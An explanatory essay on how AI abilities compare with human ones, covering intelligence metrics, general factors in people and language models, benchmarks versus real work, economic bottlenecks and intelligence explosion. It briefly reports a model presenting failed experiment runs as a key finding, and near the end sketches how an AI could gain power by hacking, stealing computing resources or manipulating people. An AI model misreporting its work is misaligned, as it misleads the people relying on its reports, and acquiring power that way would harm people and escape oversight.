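Some critics think the search for a better formula is misguided. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He argued that no one has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent, which should be possible if there were a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

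Kelly made the same point about machines. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, and Google can store more information than anyone can remember, yet nobody calls either superhuman. Kelly expected that AI systems would surpass people in many dimensions, but that no single system would do everything better. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class surpass humans in strength, speed and precision, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity.

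Kelly also argued, as Goldfeder and colleagues later did, that an all-purpose mind can't match specialised ones. But a better design or more computing power can improve several abilities at once, as it did with both of Gemini's scores. The comparison with physical machines is a reason to doubt that one system will soon dominate people, but it doesn't make "smarter" meaningless, since a system could lose to people at a few tasks and be better at nearly all the rest.

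Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection to weights more precise. They imagine listing every type of task, deciding how much each matters, and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for failing at something important. One method might then give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, gives a very different score. Choosing between the arithmetic and geometric means is a simple example of choosing between such methods.

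They also deny that one underlying ability would settle the matter. Seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping a cup and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but they may have little in common. Even if IQ tests predict broader abilities in humans, a machine can do well on them without those abilities.

Instead of a scale, they distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles human thinking, from "strange intelligence", which does not. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and a dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A system can also behave in familiar ways while working very differently inside, as language models do when they add 36 and 59. On this view, AI could become extremely capable without going through a stage where its abilities look human, so people who expect a humanlike machine to appear first as a warning might not notice a superhuman one.

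Comparing systems two at a time by the number of tasks each wins can leave no overall winner, though this method may seem to avoid weights. Suppose three systems rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no system beats both of the others.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters in this way and runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem. With a finite number of voters and at least three options, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

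- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Breaking the third condition would mean judging intelligence by one task. Alexander shows that this fails because, for any agent and any one environment, a second agent can earn the same reward by following a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments, some voting rules meet all three conditions, but the proof gives no way to write one down. Adding up scores avoids Arrow's theorem by counting how much each system wins by, but this requires a common unit and a set of weights.

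### Comparisons that hold under many weightings

These objections are weaker against dominance, because it needs no weights. If m(t) is at least h(t) for every task t, then Σ w(t) × (m(t) − h(t)) can't be negative for any non-negative weights w(t). Clipping the scores or switching to a geometric mean can't put the human ahead either. Model X and Model Y might give different sizes for the machine's lead, but they would put the same side ahead.

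Whether one agent dominates another still depends on the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice and punishes the other. A claim of dominance therefore makes sense only for a restricted list, such as the tasks that people care about.

Even when neither side dominates, the result can be the same under most weightings. If arithmetic has a share w of the total weight, the calculator's clipped average is 3w − 3(1 − w), which is positive only when w is more than one half. The calculator therefore counts as better overall only if arithmetic gets more weight than summarising, planning, conversation and counting objects combined. The balanced system scores higher than the average person unless counting objects has more than two thirds of the weight.

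If someone picks the five weights at random, with every combination equally likely, the calculator beats the average person 1 time in 16, and the balanced system does so 80 times in 81. The choice of weights is arbitrary, but some comparisons come out the same way under most choices. The weights matter most for a system with large strengths and equally large weaknesses, such as one that scores +2 on half the tasks and −2 on the others. For such a system, reporting its score on each task is more informative than arguing about its total.

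Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If a chess program can be narrower than a person by nearly all plausible measures, some AI system could one day be more capable than a person by nearly all plausible measures, though the objection to a single exact score would still stand.

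Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues made a similar point as a joke in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on April 1, 2017. They claim to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of their arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They conclude that any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts seem to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

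The parody works because size does have many dimensions, and there is no single correct formula for combining them. A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. A cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is clearly larger, and we don't need a formula to see that. One thing can therefore be larger or more intelligent than another in the ordinary sense, even though size and intelligence have many dimensions.

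Garfinkel and colleagues also joke that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This is true whether or not the machine is larger than the human. Claims that AI can't surpass people because people can use AI have the same problem, since they change the human baseline from unaided to aided performance.

Length, width and weight usually increase together, so it is easy to find objects that are larger than a person in every way. The analogy is limited because mental abilities might not increase together in machines, and the parody gives no evidence that they do.

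## Whether ability at one task predicts ability at others

In people, mental abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who scores above average at verbal reasoning usually scores above average at numerical reasoning too, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this tendency as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. It doesn't extend to every system, since a calculator's skill at arithmetic isn't good evidence that it can write or plan. Researchers have looked for such correlations in people, chimpanzees and thousands of language models.

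### The general factor in people

Psychologists call the pattern of positive correlations between mental tests the positive manifold. Charles Spearman, who described it in 1904, proposed that a single ability contributes to every test, and this became known as the general factor, or g. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person's score on a test is:

x = λg + e

Here x is the score and g is the person's general ability, both in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and e covers everything else, such as a special talent or a lucky guess. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. In each test, g accounts for a share λ² of the variation in people's scores.

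*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts that share at 40–60% for typical intelligence tests. A loading of 0.7 falls within this range, since 0.7² = 0.49. Someone two standard deviations above average in g ranks higher than about 98% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, this person has only a 2.5% chance of scoring below average on any one test with that loading. But the chance of at least one below-average score is 22% over ten such tests and 92% over a hundred. So even among people, general superiority rarely means superiority at every task when the list of tasks is long.

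Similar tests correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so later researchers added group factors. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes the result as a hierarchy, with single tests at the bottom and broad abilities such as fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge) above them. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, so g is at the top. Most researchers accept this hierarchy as a description of the scores but disagree about what g is.

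### Why people's scores go together

Spearman thought g reflected mental energy, and others have suggested mental speed. On both views, g is a real property of each person's mind that causes good or bad performance. But g could instead be only a summary of performance, as a price index summarises prices without causing them.

The sampling theory, which dates from 1916, explains correlations between tests without assuming a general ability. It holds that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. If the mind had 100 unrelated processes of equal importance and each test used 50 of them at random, two tests would share 25 on average, and their scores would have a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5. Two tests that each had a loading of 0.7 on a general ability would have almost the same correlation, 0.49.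 The correlation would disappear if each test measured a single process, but nobody seems able to build such a test.

A third theory, mutualism, holds that growth in one ability helps others grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who started out better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a theory based on g. But the study covered only two abilities, and its participants were already past most of childhood when it began.

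These theories give no reason to expect a calculator to have other abilities, because its circuit does one kind of work and never develops. It is less clear how they apply to language models. Shared processes could link a model's skills, and Llama 3.1 8B seems to use the same circuits for adding numbers and counting months. But a model doesn't grow up as a child does, and it is unclear whether it has anything like mental energy.

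### People who calculate brilliantly and struggle with most other things

Savants have one outstanding skill and serious difficulties in most other areas. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described twin brothers who had spent most of their lives in institutions. They could name the day of the week for any date within tens of thousands of years, but they couldn't reliably add or subtract.

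The range of dates makes the skill look harder than it is. The modern calendar repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, or 20,871 whole weeks, so anyone who has mastered one cycle can handle the rest. But very few people can do this in their heads, and the twins did it without the arithmetic most people would need.

In 1990, the psychologists Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor reported a case closer to ordinary calculation. A young autistic man who did not speak could recognise prime numbers and break numbers into their factors faster than someone with mathematical training.

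Savants are rare, and tests that depend on language can understate their general ability. Their existence is also compatible with the general factor, because a correlation of 0.5 between two tests means that one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, which allows for many exceptions. But these cases suggest that even a human brain can calculate superbly without many of the abilities that usually accompany that skill.

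### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

The best-known claim that an animal beats people at a mental task comes from *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University. They had taught several chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the main test, five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they had replaced. Five squares can be touched in 120 orders, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

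Inoue and Matsuzawa varied how long the numerals stayed visible. At 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which leaves little time to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed at about 80%.

Ayumu had far more practice at the task than the students. In 2009 the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed that people who practised could match Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found that trained people did at least as well. The original study also compared an exceptional chimpanzee with ordinary students. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse when the display time was shorter, as the students did.

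The experiment shows that a chimpanzee can beat unpractised people and equal practised ones at a demanding memory task, despite being far less capable than people at language, mathematics and most other things, so it doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories for numerals than people. Abilities that depend on special senses, such as a bat's use of echoes, are better evidence that animals can beat people at minor skills. Such a skill is also weak evidence of the animal's general ability.

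### The general factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a mental test. Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among models than among people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73 across 591 models.

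Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It lists many models several times, once for each setting of how much they reason before answering. Ninety-six entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Across these, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the total variation. The 40–60% figure for people comes from a slightly different method, but a single component clearly accounts for more of the variation among models than among people.

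Zhu tested whether four of the benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, measure something separate from the rest. Under a rule fixed in advance, they did not form a factor of their own. A model's average on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its scores on these four. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

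*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The number of additional factors is less certain. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors in total and another found eight, partly because the studies used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

### Why the models' scores go together

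Vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both. Most of the correlation would vanish among children of the same age. Differences in size and release date have a similar effect among language models, since larger models tend to be better at nearly everything and newer ones benefit from better data and training methods.

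Ryan Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured the effect of model size using the scores of 4,395 models on the same 19 reasoning tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's number of parameters, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tests became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. People have no equivalent, because nobody can raise a person's scores on every test by giving them ten times as many neurons.

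Size is only part of the explanation, though. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. If each test correlated that strongly with size and the tests had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, about half the observed 0.73.

Companies don't publish the sizes of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates in place of size. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date reduced that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out the possibility that there was no real reduction.

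Most language models learn from similar web text, and developers improve them against many of the same benchmarks. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI advances fastest where data and tests are plentiful, and slowly at skills that leave few traces in text, such as noticing that one's own approach is failing. They asked leading models to build a web app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board but often set up impossible positions, which they did not check with the chess software they had already loaded.

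If companies neglect the same skills, their models will have similar weaknesses. Those weaknesses hardly affect the correlations, because a test that every model fails can't reveal differences between them.

### What a correlation leaves out

Before looking for factors, Zhu subtracts each benchmark's average from every model's score on that benchmark and divides by that benchmark's spread. This is standard practice, but it removes the information needed to compare models with people. If every model gained 20 points on one test, the correlations would stay the same, even though some models might have overtaken people on that test.

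Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 out of 100 at arithmetic, and 10, 15 and 20 at counting objects in a picture. Among these models, arithmetic scores predict counting scores perfectly. A person who scores 10 at arithmetic and 95 at counting is still far better at counting than any of them, but one could not infer this from the correlation.

The human general factor, g, also doesn't reflect weaknesses that everyone shares, because it describes only differences between people. For example, everyone is very bad at multiplying 1,000-digit numbers, but this doesn't show up in g.

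Haznitrama and colleagues gave models and people the same tests. In one, tokens are hidden in boxes, and the player opens the boxes one at a time, trying not to reopen those already found empty. A perfect score is 1. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 on one version that showed the boxes as a picture. It scored 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

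People solved about 81% of a set of pattern puzzles made of pictures but only about 44% of similar puzzles made of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99. The human groups were small, but that doesn't affect GPT-5's scores. An employer who saw a person solve the symbol puzzles could reasonably expect that person to solve the picture puzzles too, but the same expectation would often be wrong for a model.

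The same score can predict different performance for a model and a person. Mineault and colleagues compare the length of task a model completes half the time with the length it completes 80% of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. The 80% length is about a fifth of the 50% length for recent models but a twenty-fifth for people, because people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

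Suppose a model and a person both succeed at half of all 16-hour tasks. The model would reach 80% on tasks of about three hours, and the person only on tasks of about 40 minutes. If their success rates follow a Weibull curve (a standard type of curve) fitted to these figures, the person would do better on 160-hour tasks, succeeding about 21% of the time against the model's 3%. Which of them did better would therefore depend on the length of the tasks, even though they score the same at 16 hours.

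Tests of personality and values raise a related problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that when models fill in personality questionnaires, their answers don't group into the same traits as human answers. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that tests calibrated on human populations are not valid measurements of a language model. Evidence about personality tests doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way, but it is a reason to check whether they work for models.

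A correlation between two skills in people justifies inferring one from the other in a machine only if there is evidence that whatever links them in people also links them in the machine. For example, extensive knowledge in a person is good evidence of a working long-term memory, because people have to remember what they learn. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in training, before anyone uses it, so it can have extensive knowledge and still retain nothing from yesterday's conversation.

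### Measured profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%, based on their scores in ten abilities. Both models did well on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories.

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a version of the hierarchy with g at the top. Psychologists built that theory from the way human scores cluster, so it is a reasonable list of human abilities, but it may divide a machine's abilities incorrectly. The results are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

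In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework for producing better profiles, but they illustrated it with imaginary systems and reported no measurements. They want tests that developers have never seen, with an independent party checking both the tests and the results. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Therefore, no full, up-to-date profile yet compares a leading model with a representative sample of adults.

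### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance at its own staff's work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167.

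In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean the model could take over the task. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The index was a good guide to how the two leading models compared in that round.

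A score of 65% still meant failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 designed a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Both models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

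In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four other newer ones on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

Two models with similar index scores can also differ considerably at a particular kind of work, even when benchmarks correlate strongly. In Zhu's data, an average of the other benchmarks left 23% of the variation in the work benchmarks unexplained. If the unexplained parts are independent, two models with the same average would typically differ by √(2 × 0.23), or about 0.7 standard deviations, on a work benchmark. When the correlation is high across a hundred models, the average can easily be used to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it helps much less in choosing between the two strongest.

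A model can do well on many kinds of professional work and still be bad at another. OpenAI reported that its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

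The differences can be larger still for skills further from text. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2. On a software engineering test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, they scored 64.9% and 29.8%. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% on the robot test, so the new release more than doubled that score, while raising the software score by about a quarter.

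## What a few superhuman skills change in forecasts of AI

When a model suddenly improves at one skill, as Fable 5.2 did at controlling a robot, how much that matters depends on how much further the skill can improve and which other skills rely on it. Machines became far better than people at multiplication without gaining any other ability from it. But a machine that became very good at designing machines might soon be good at many other things.

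### Room above the human level

The best possible performance at long multiplication is far above the best human performance. On tasks with such a large gap, AI need not slow down when it reaches human level, because that level reflects how brains happened to evolve, not a limit in the task. Programs that learn only by copying people may be an exception. Their examples contain nothing better than human performance, so their progress may stall near that level until they get another kind of feedback, such as the result of a game or a check on a proof.

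Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how far a machine could exceed human experts in general. Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best achieve one's goals, so anything that limits prediction also limits a machine's possible lead. Some writers, including Neil Lawrence, think this limit is severe. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow with time. If they doubled every two days, measurements would have to be twice as accurate to forecast two days further ahead, and about 1,000 times as accurate to forecast 20 days further ahead.

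Sotala accepts that such limits exist but says people may be nowhere near them. Experts mostly work by recognising situations, and in unfamiliar ones they simulate what might happen next. Sotala illustrates recognition with a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a fire lieutenant ordered a crew out of a house because a kitchen fire seemed too hot and too quiet. The floor collapsed as soon as they had left, because the real fire was in a basement the lieutenant didn't know about. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on people at both recognition and simulation. This is plausible, since a program could learn from the records of thousands of basement fires, far more than one firefighter sees in a career.

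People become experts only where they get good feedback. Sotala reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and people who select students perform badly. Machines may have more room to improve on people in the second group. But if people perform badly because the outcome is mostly luck, as Dawes suspected of students' later success, a machine can't do much better either.

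There turned out to be plenty of room to outperform chess masters and mathematicians. Quick, reliable feedback helps people learn, but it helps machines more because they can practise millions of times. The skill of human experts is therefore a poor guide to how far a machine could surpass them.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

Forecasters also want to know how long a machine will take to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this stage to be short. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, sets out the argument that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to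 Einstein in a day.

Data that Katja Grace collected for AI Impacts suggest the opposite. Chess programs took about fifty years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. In Go, the best program of 1997 needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and no program beat a world champion until 2016.

Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make some brains work worse than others. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design. People could therefore differ widely in ability even though their brains share nearly the same design. Scott Alexander thought this left a puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than any gap between people.

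He also considered whether people play chess with brains built for something else. He compared them to a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that runs only Minecraft. The child needs a calculator and builds one out of Minecraft blocks, but it performs only a few operations a second, however powerful the computer is. If chess is like this, the worst players are about as bad as possible, and the best have found a way to use more of the brain's power. This matches Moravec's account of arithmetic.

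The theory predicts a narrow gap between the worst and best humans in skills that evolution did shape, such as steering around obstacles. Yet in 2017, self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They have since improved, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than human drivers.

Scott Alexander also suggested, using the example of self-driving cars, that a machine's average could fall in the human range even if none of its component skills did. The cars had faster reactions than any driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He was surprised that such averages fell in the human range so often. A likely reason, given in a reader's comment on his post, is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance.

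Finally, he suggested that the human range really is wide, because people are so far beyond other animals. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's is only slightly larger than that range. He acknowledged that brain volume is a weak measure of intelligence.

Another reader pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. With about 30 legal moves a turn, looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold gain takes about eight years. Fifty years would add only about six moves to the search, or somewhat more for a program that skips bad sequences.

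At the same rate of improvement, a machine would go from the arithmetic speed of Nordhaus's standard person to that of Shukla, who is 15 times as fast, in under seven years. So even if people differ by similar amounts in two tasks, the human range can look wide in one and narrow in the other because performance responds differently to computing power.

Computing power for AI now grows much faster than it did for chess. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Fifty years of hardware improvement alone multiplies computing power by about 600 million, an increase that tenfold yearly growth achieves in less than nine years.

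AI crossed the human range even faster in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of simple word problems from about five years ago, on which an OpenAI model scored 55% and children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. By 2026, an OpenAI model was solving problems that no mathematician had solved. Chess is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will now take to cross the human range, though mathematics may suit machines unusually well.

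### One fast step in a slow process

A machine can far outdo people at a task without changing much else, if the task is only one part of a larger job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take the same amount of time. If sᵢ is the speed of task i compared with today's, output per hour is the harmonic mean of the ten speeds:

output = 10 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₀)

Today every task has speed 1, so output is 1. Making one task infinitely fast removes one term from the sum and raises output to 10/9. Speeding up a single task can therefore raise output by at most about 11%, because the other nine tasks still limit it.

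| Tasks that become faster | Output if they are 10 times as fast | Output if they are a trillion times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 5.26 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 trillion |

This helps explain why the trillionfold improvement in computing that Nordhaus measured did not make people a trillion times richer. Wages rose only about tenfold over the same period, and much of that rise had nothing to do with computers. Because the model assumes a fixed list of tasks, it leaves out the benefit of new kinds of work that cheaper computing made possible, such as simulating pollution, which nobody would have attempted by hand.

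It also suggests that making AI cheaper at work it already does quickly will have little effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. In the table's first row, going from 10 times as fast to a trillion times as fast adds only about 1% to output. Lower costs would matter more if they led people to use AI for other tasks.

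Economists call such tasks weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth however well machines do the rest. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a share w of equally important tasks becomes infinitely fast and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

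(1 − w)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. With one task in ten automated, the gain is 4% at σ = 0.25, 11% at σ = 0.5 and 52% at σ = 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on σ, which is hard to measure for tasks machines have never done. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model with weak links to American data and found that automation would speed up growth, but slowly.

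Genewein and colleagues note that tasks that still require people become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. The ten-task model shows how much that pressure could grow. Making the first task infinitely fast raises output by 11%, and the second raises it by another 12.5%. The eighth adds 50%, the ninth doubles output, and the tenth removes the limit on output. Small effects from automating the first few tasks are therefore not evidence that automating the last few would also have small effects.

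### Security flaws that people have yet to fix

Computer security provides a current example of a bottleneck. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so that they can search important software for flaws. Finding a flaw does not by itself protect users, because someone must still confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write a fix.

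Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. As of November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings. Its public ledger marked 217 of them (about 0.6%) as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since September 8 but only 15 fixes, or more than 200 new findings a day and one fix about every four days.

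Anthropic wrote in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It began to let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which shifted the bottleneck to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were published, he had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Each false report takes up time that a maintainer might have spent on a real flaw, so finding possible flaws faster could reduce output, which cannot happen in the ten-task model.

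The ledger misses some fixes. VulnCheck's own records list 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, over twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own software without the ledger recording it. The total number of fixes is therefore unknown. But by May, Anthropic itself had called the difficulty of fixing flaws compared with finding them a major challenge (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026).

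AI is also starting to do the later steps. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Attackers don't have to wait for maintainers, so they may face fewer bottlenecks when using the same skill. VulnCheck's records show little sign of this so far, with attackers using only two of the 442 flaws.

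### Skills that lead to other skills

Some skills could have effects far beyond their own task. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

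Good's definition requires superiority at everything, but his argument uses only the ability to design machines. A program that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else might therefore design a successor with all the skills it lacked. A calculator's superiority at arithmetic can't lead to general superiority in this way, because a calculator can't design machines.

How fast this happens depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. If AI's capability doubles every year, growth is exponential. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at a year, the total time for any number of doublings is less than:

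1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic. It would reach infinity after two years, which is impossible. They expect obstacles to slow growth well before then, but nobody knows at what point.

Some of those obstacles could be bottlenecks in the chips, electricity and time for experiments that AI research also needs. In the estimate above, algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year to growth in computing power, while hardware and spending contribute 1.5 and 2.5. A machine that doubled the pace of progress in algorithms alone would raise their factor from 3 to 9, and total growth from about 11-fold a year to about 34-fold. This would be a large acceleration, but sustaining an explosion would require further speedups.

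In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that would be strategically important to an AI:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategic planning
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

An AI that was very good at one of these skills could use it to acquire others. It could spend money on computers and expert advice, steal both by hacking, or persuade people to do things it couldn't do itself. Chess is not on the list because winning at chess gives an AI almost nothing it can use elsewhere.

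How much a skill matters also depends on who else has it. When navies relied on tables that human computers had calculated by hand, a navy that alone had a modern calculator would have had a great advantage. Today the same device is worth a few dollars because everyone can have one. A machine can therefore remain far better than unaided people at a task after that lead has lost its practical importance. Hacking is on Bostrom's list partly because finding a flaw is most useful to an attacker when nobody else knows about it.

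### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is not on Bostrom's list, but technology and AI research both depend on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of these problems, none of which mathematicians had solved.

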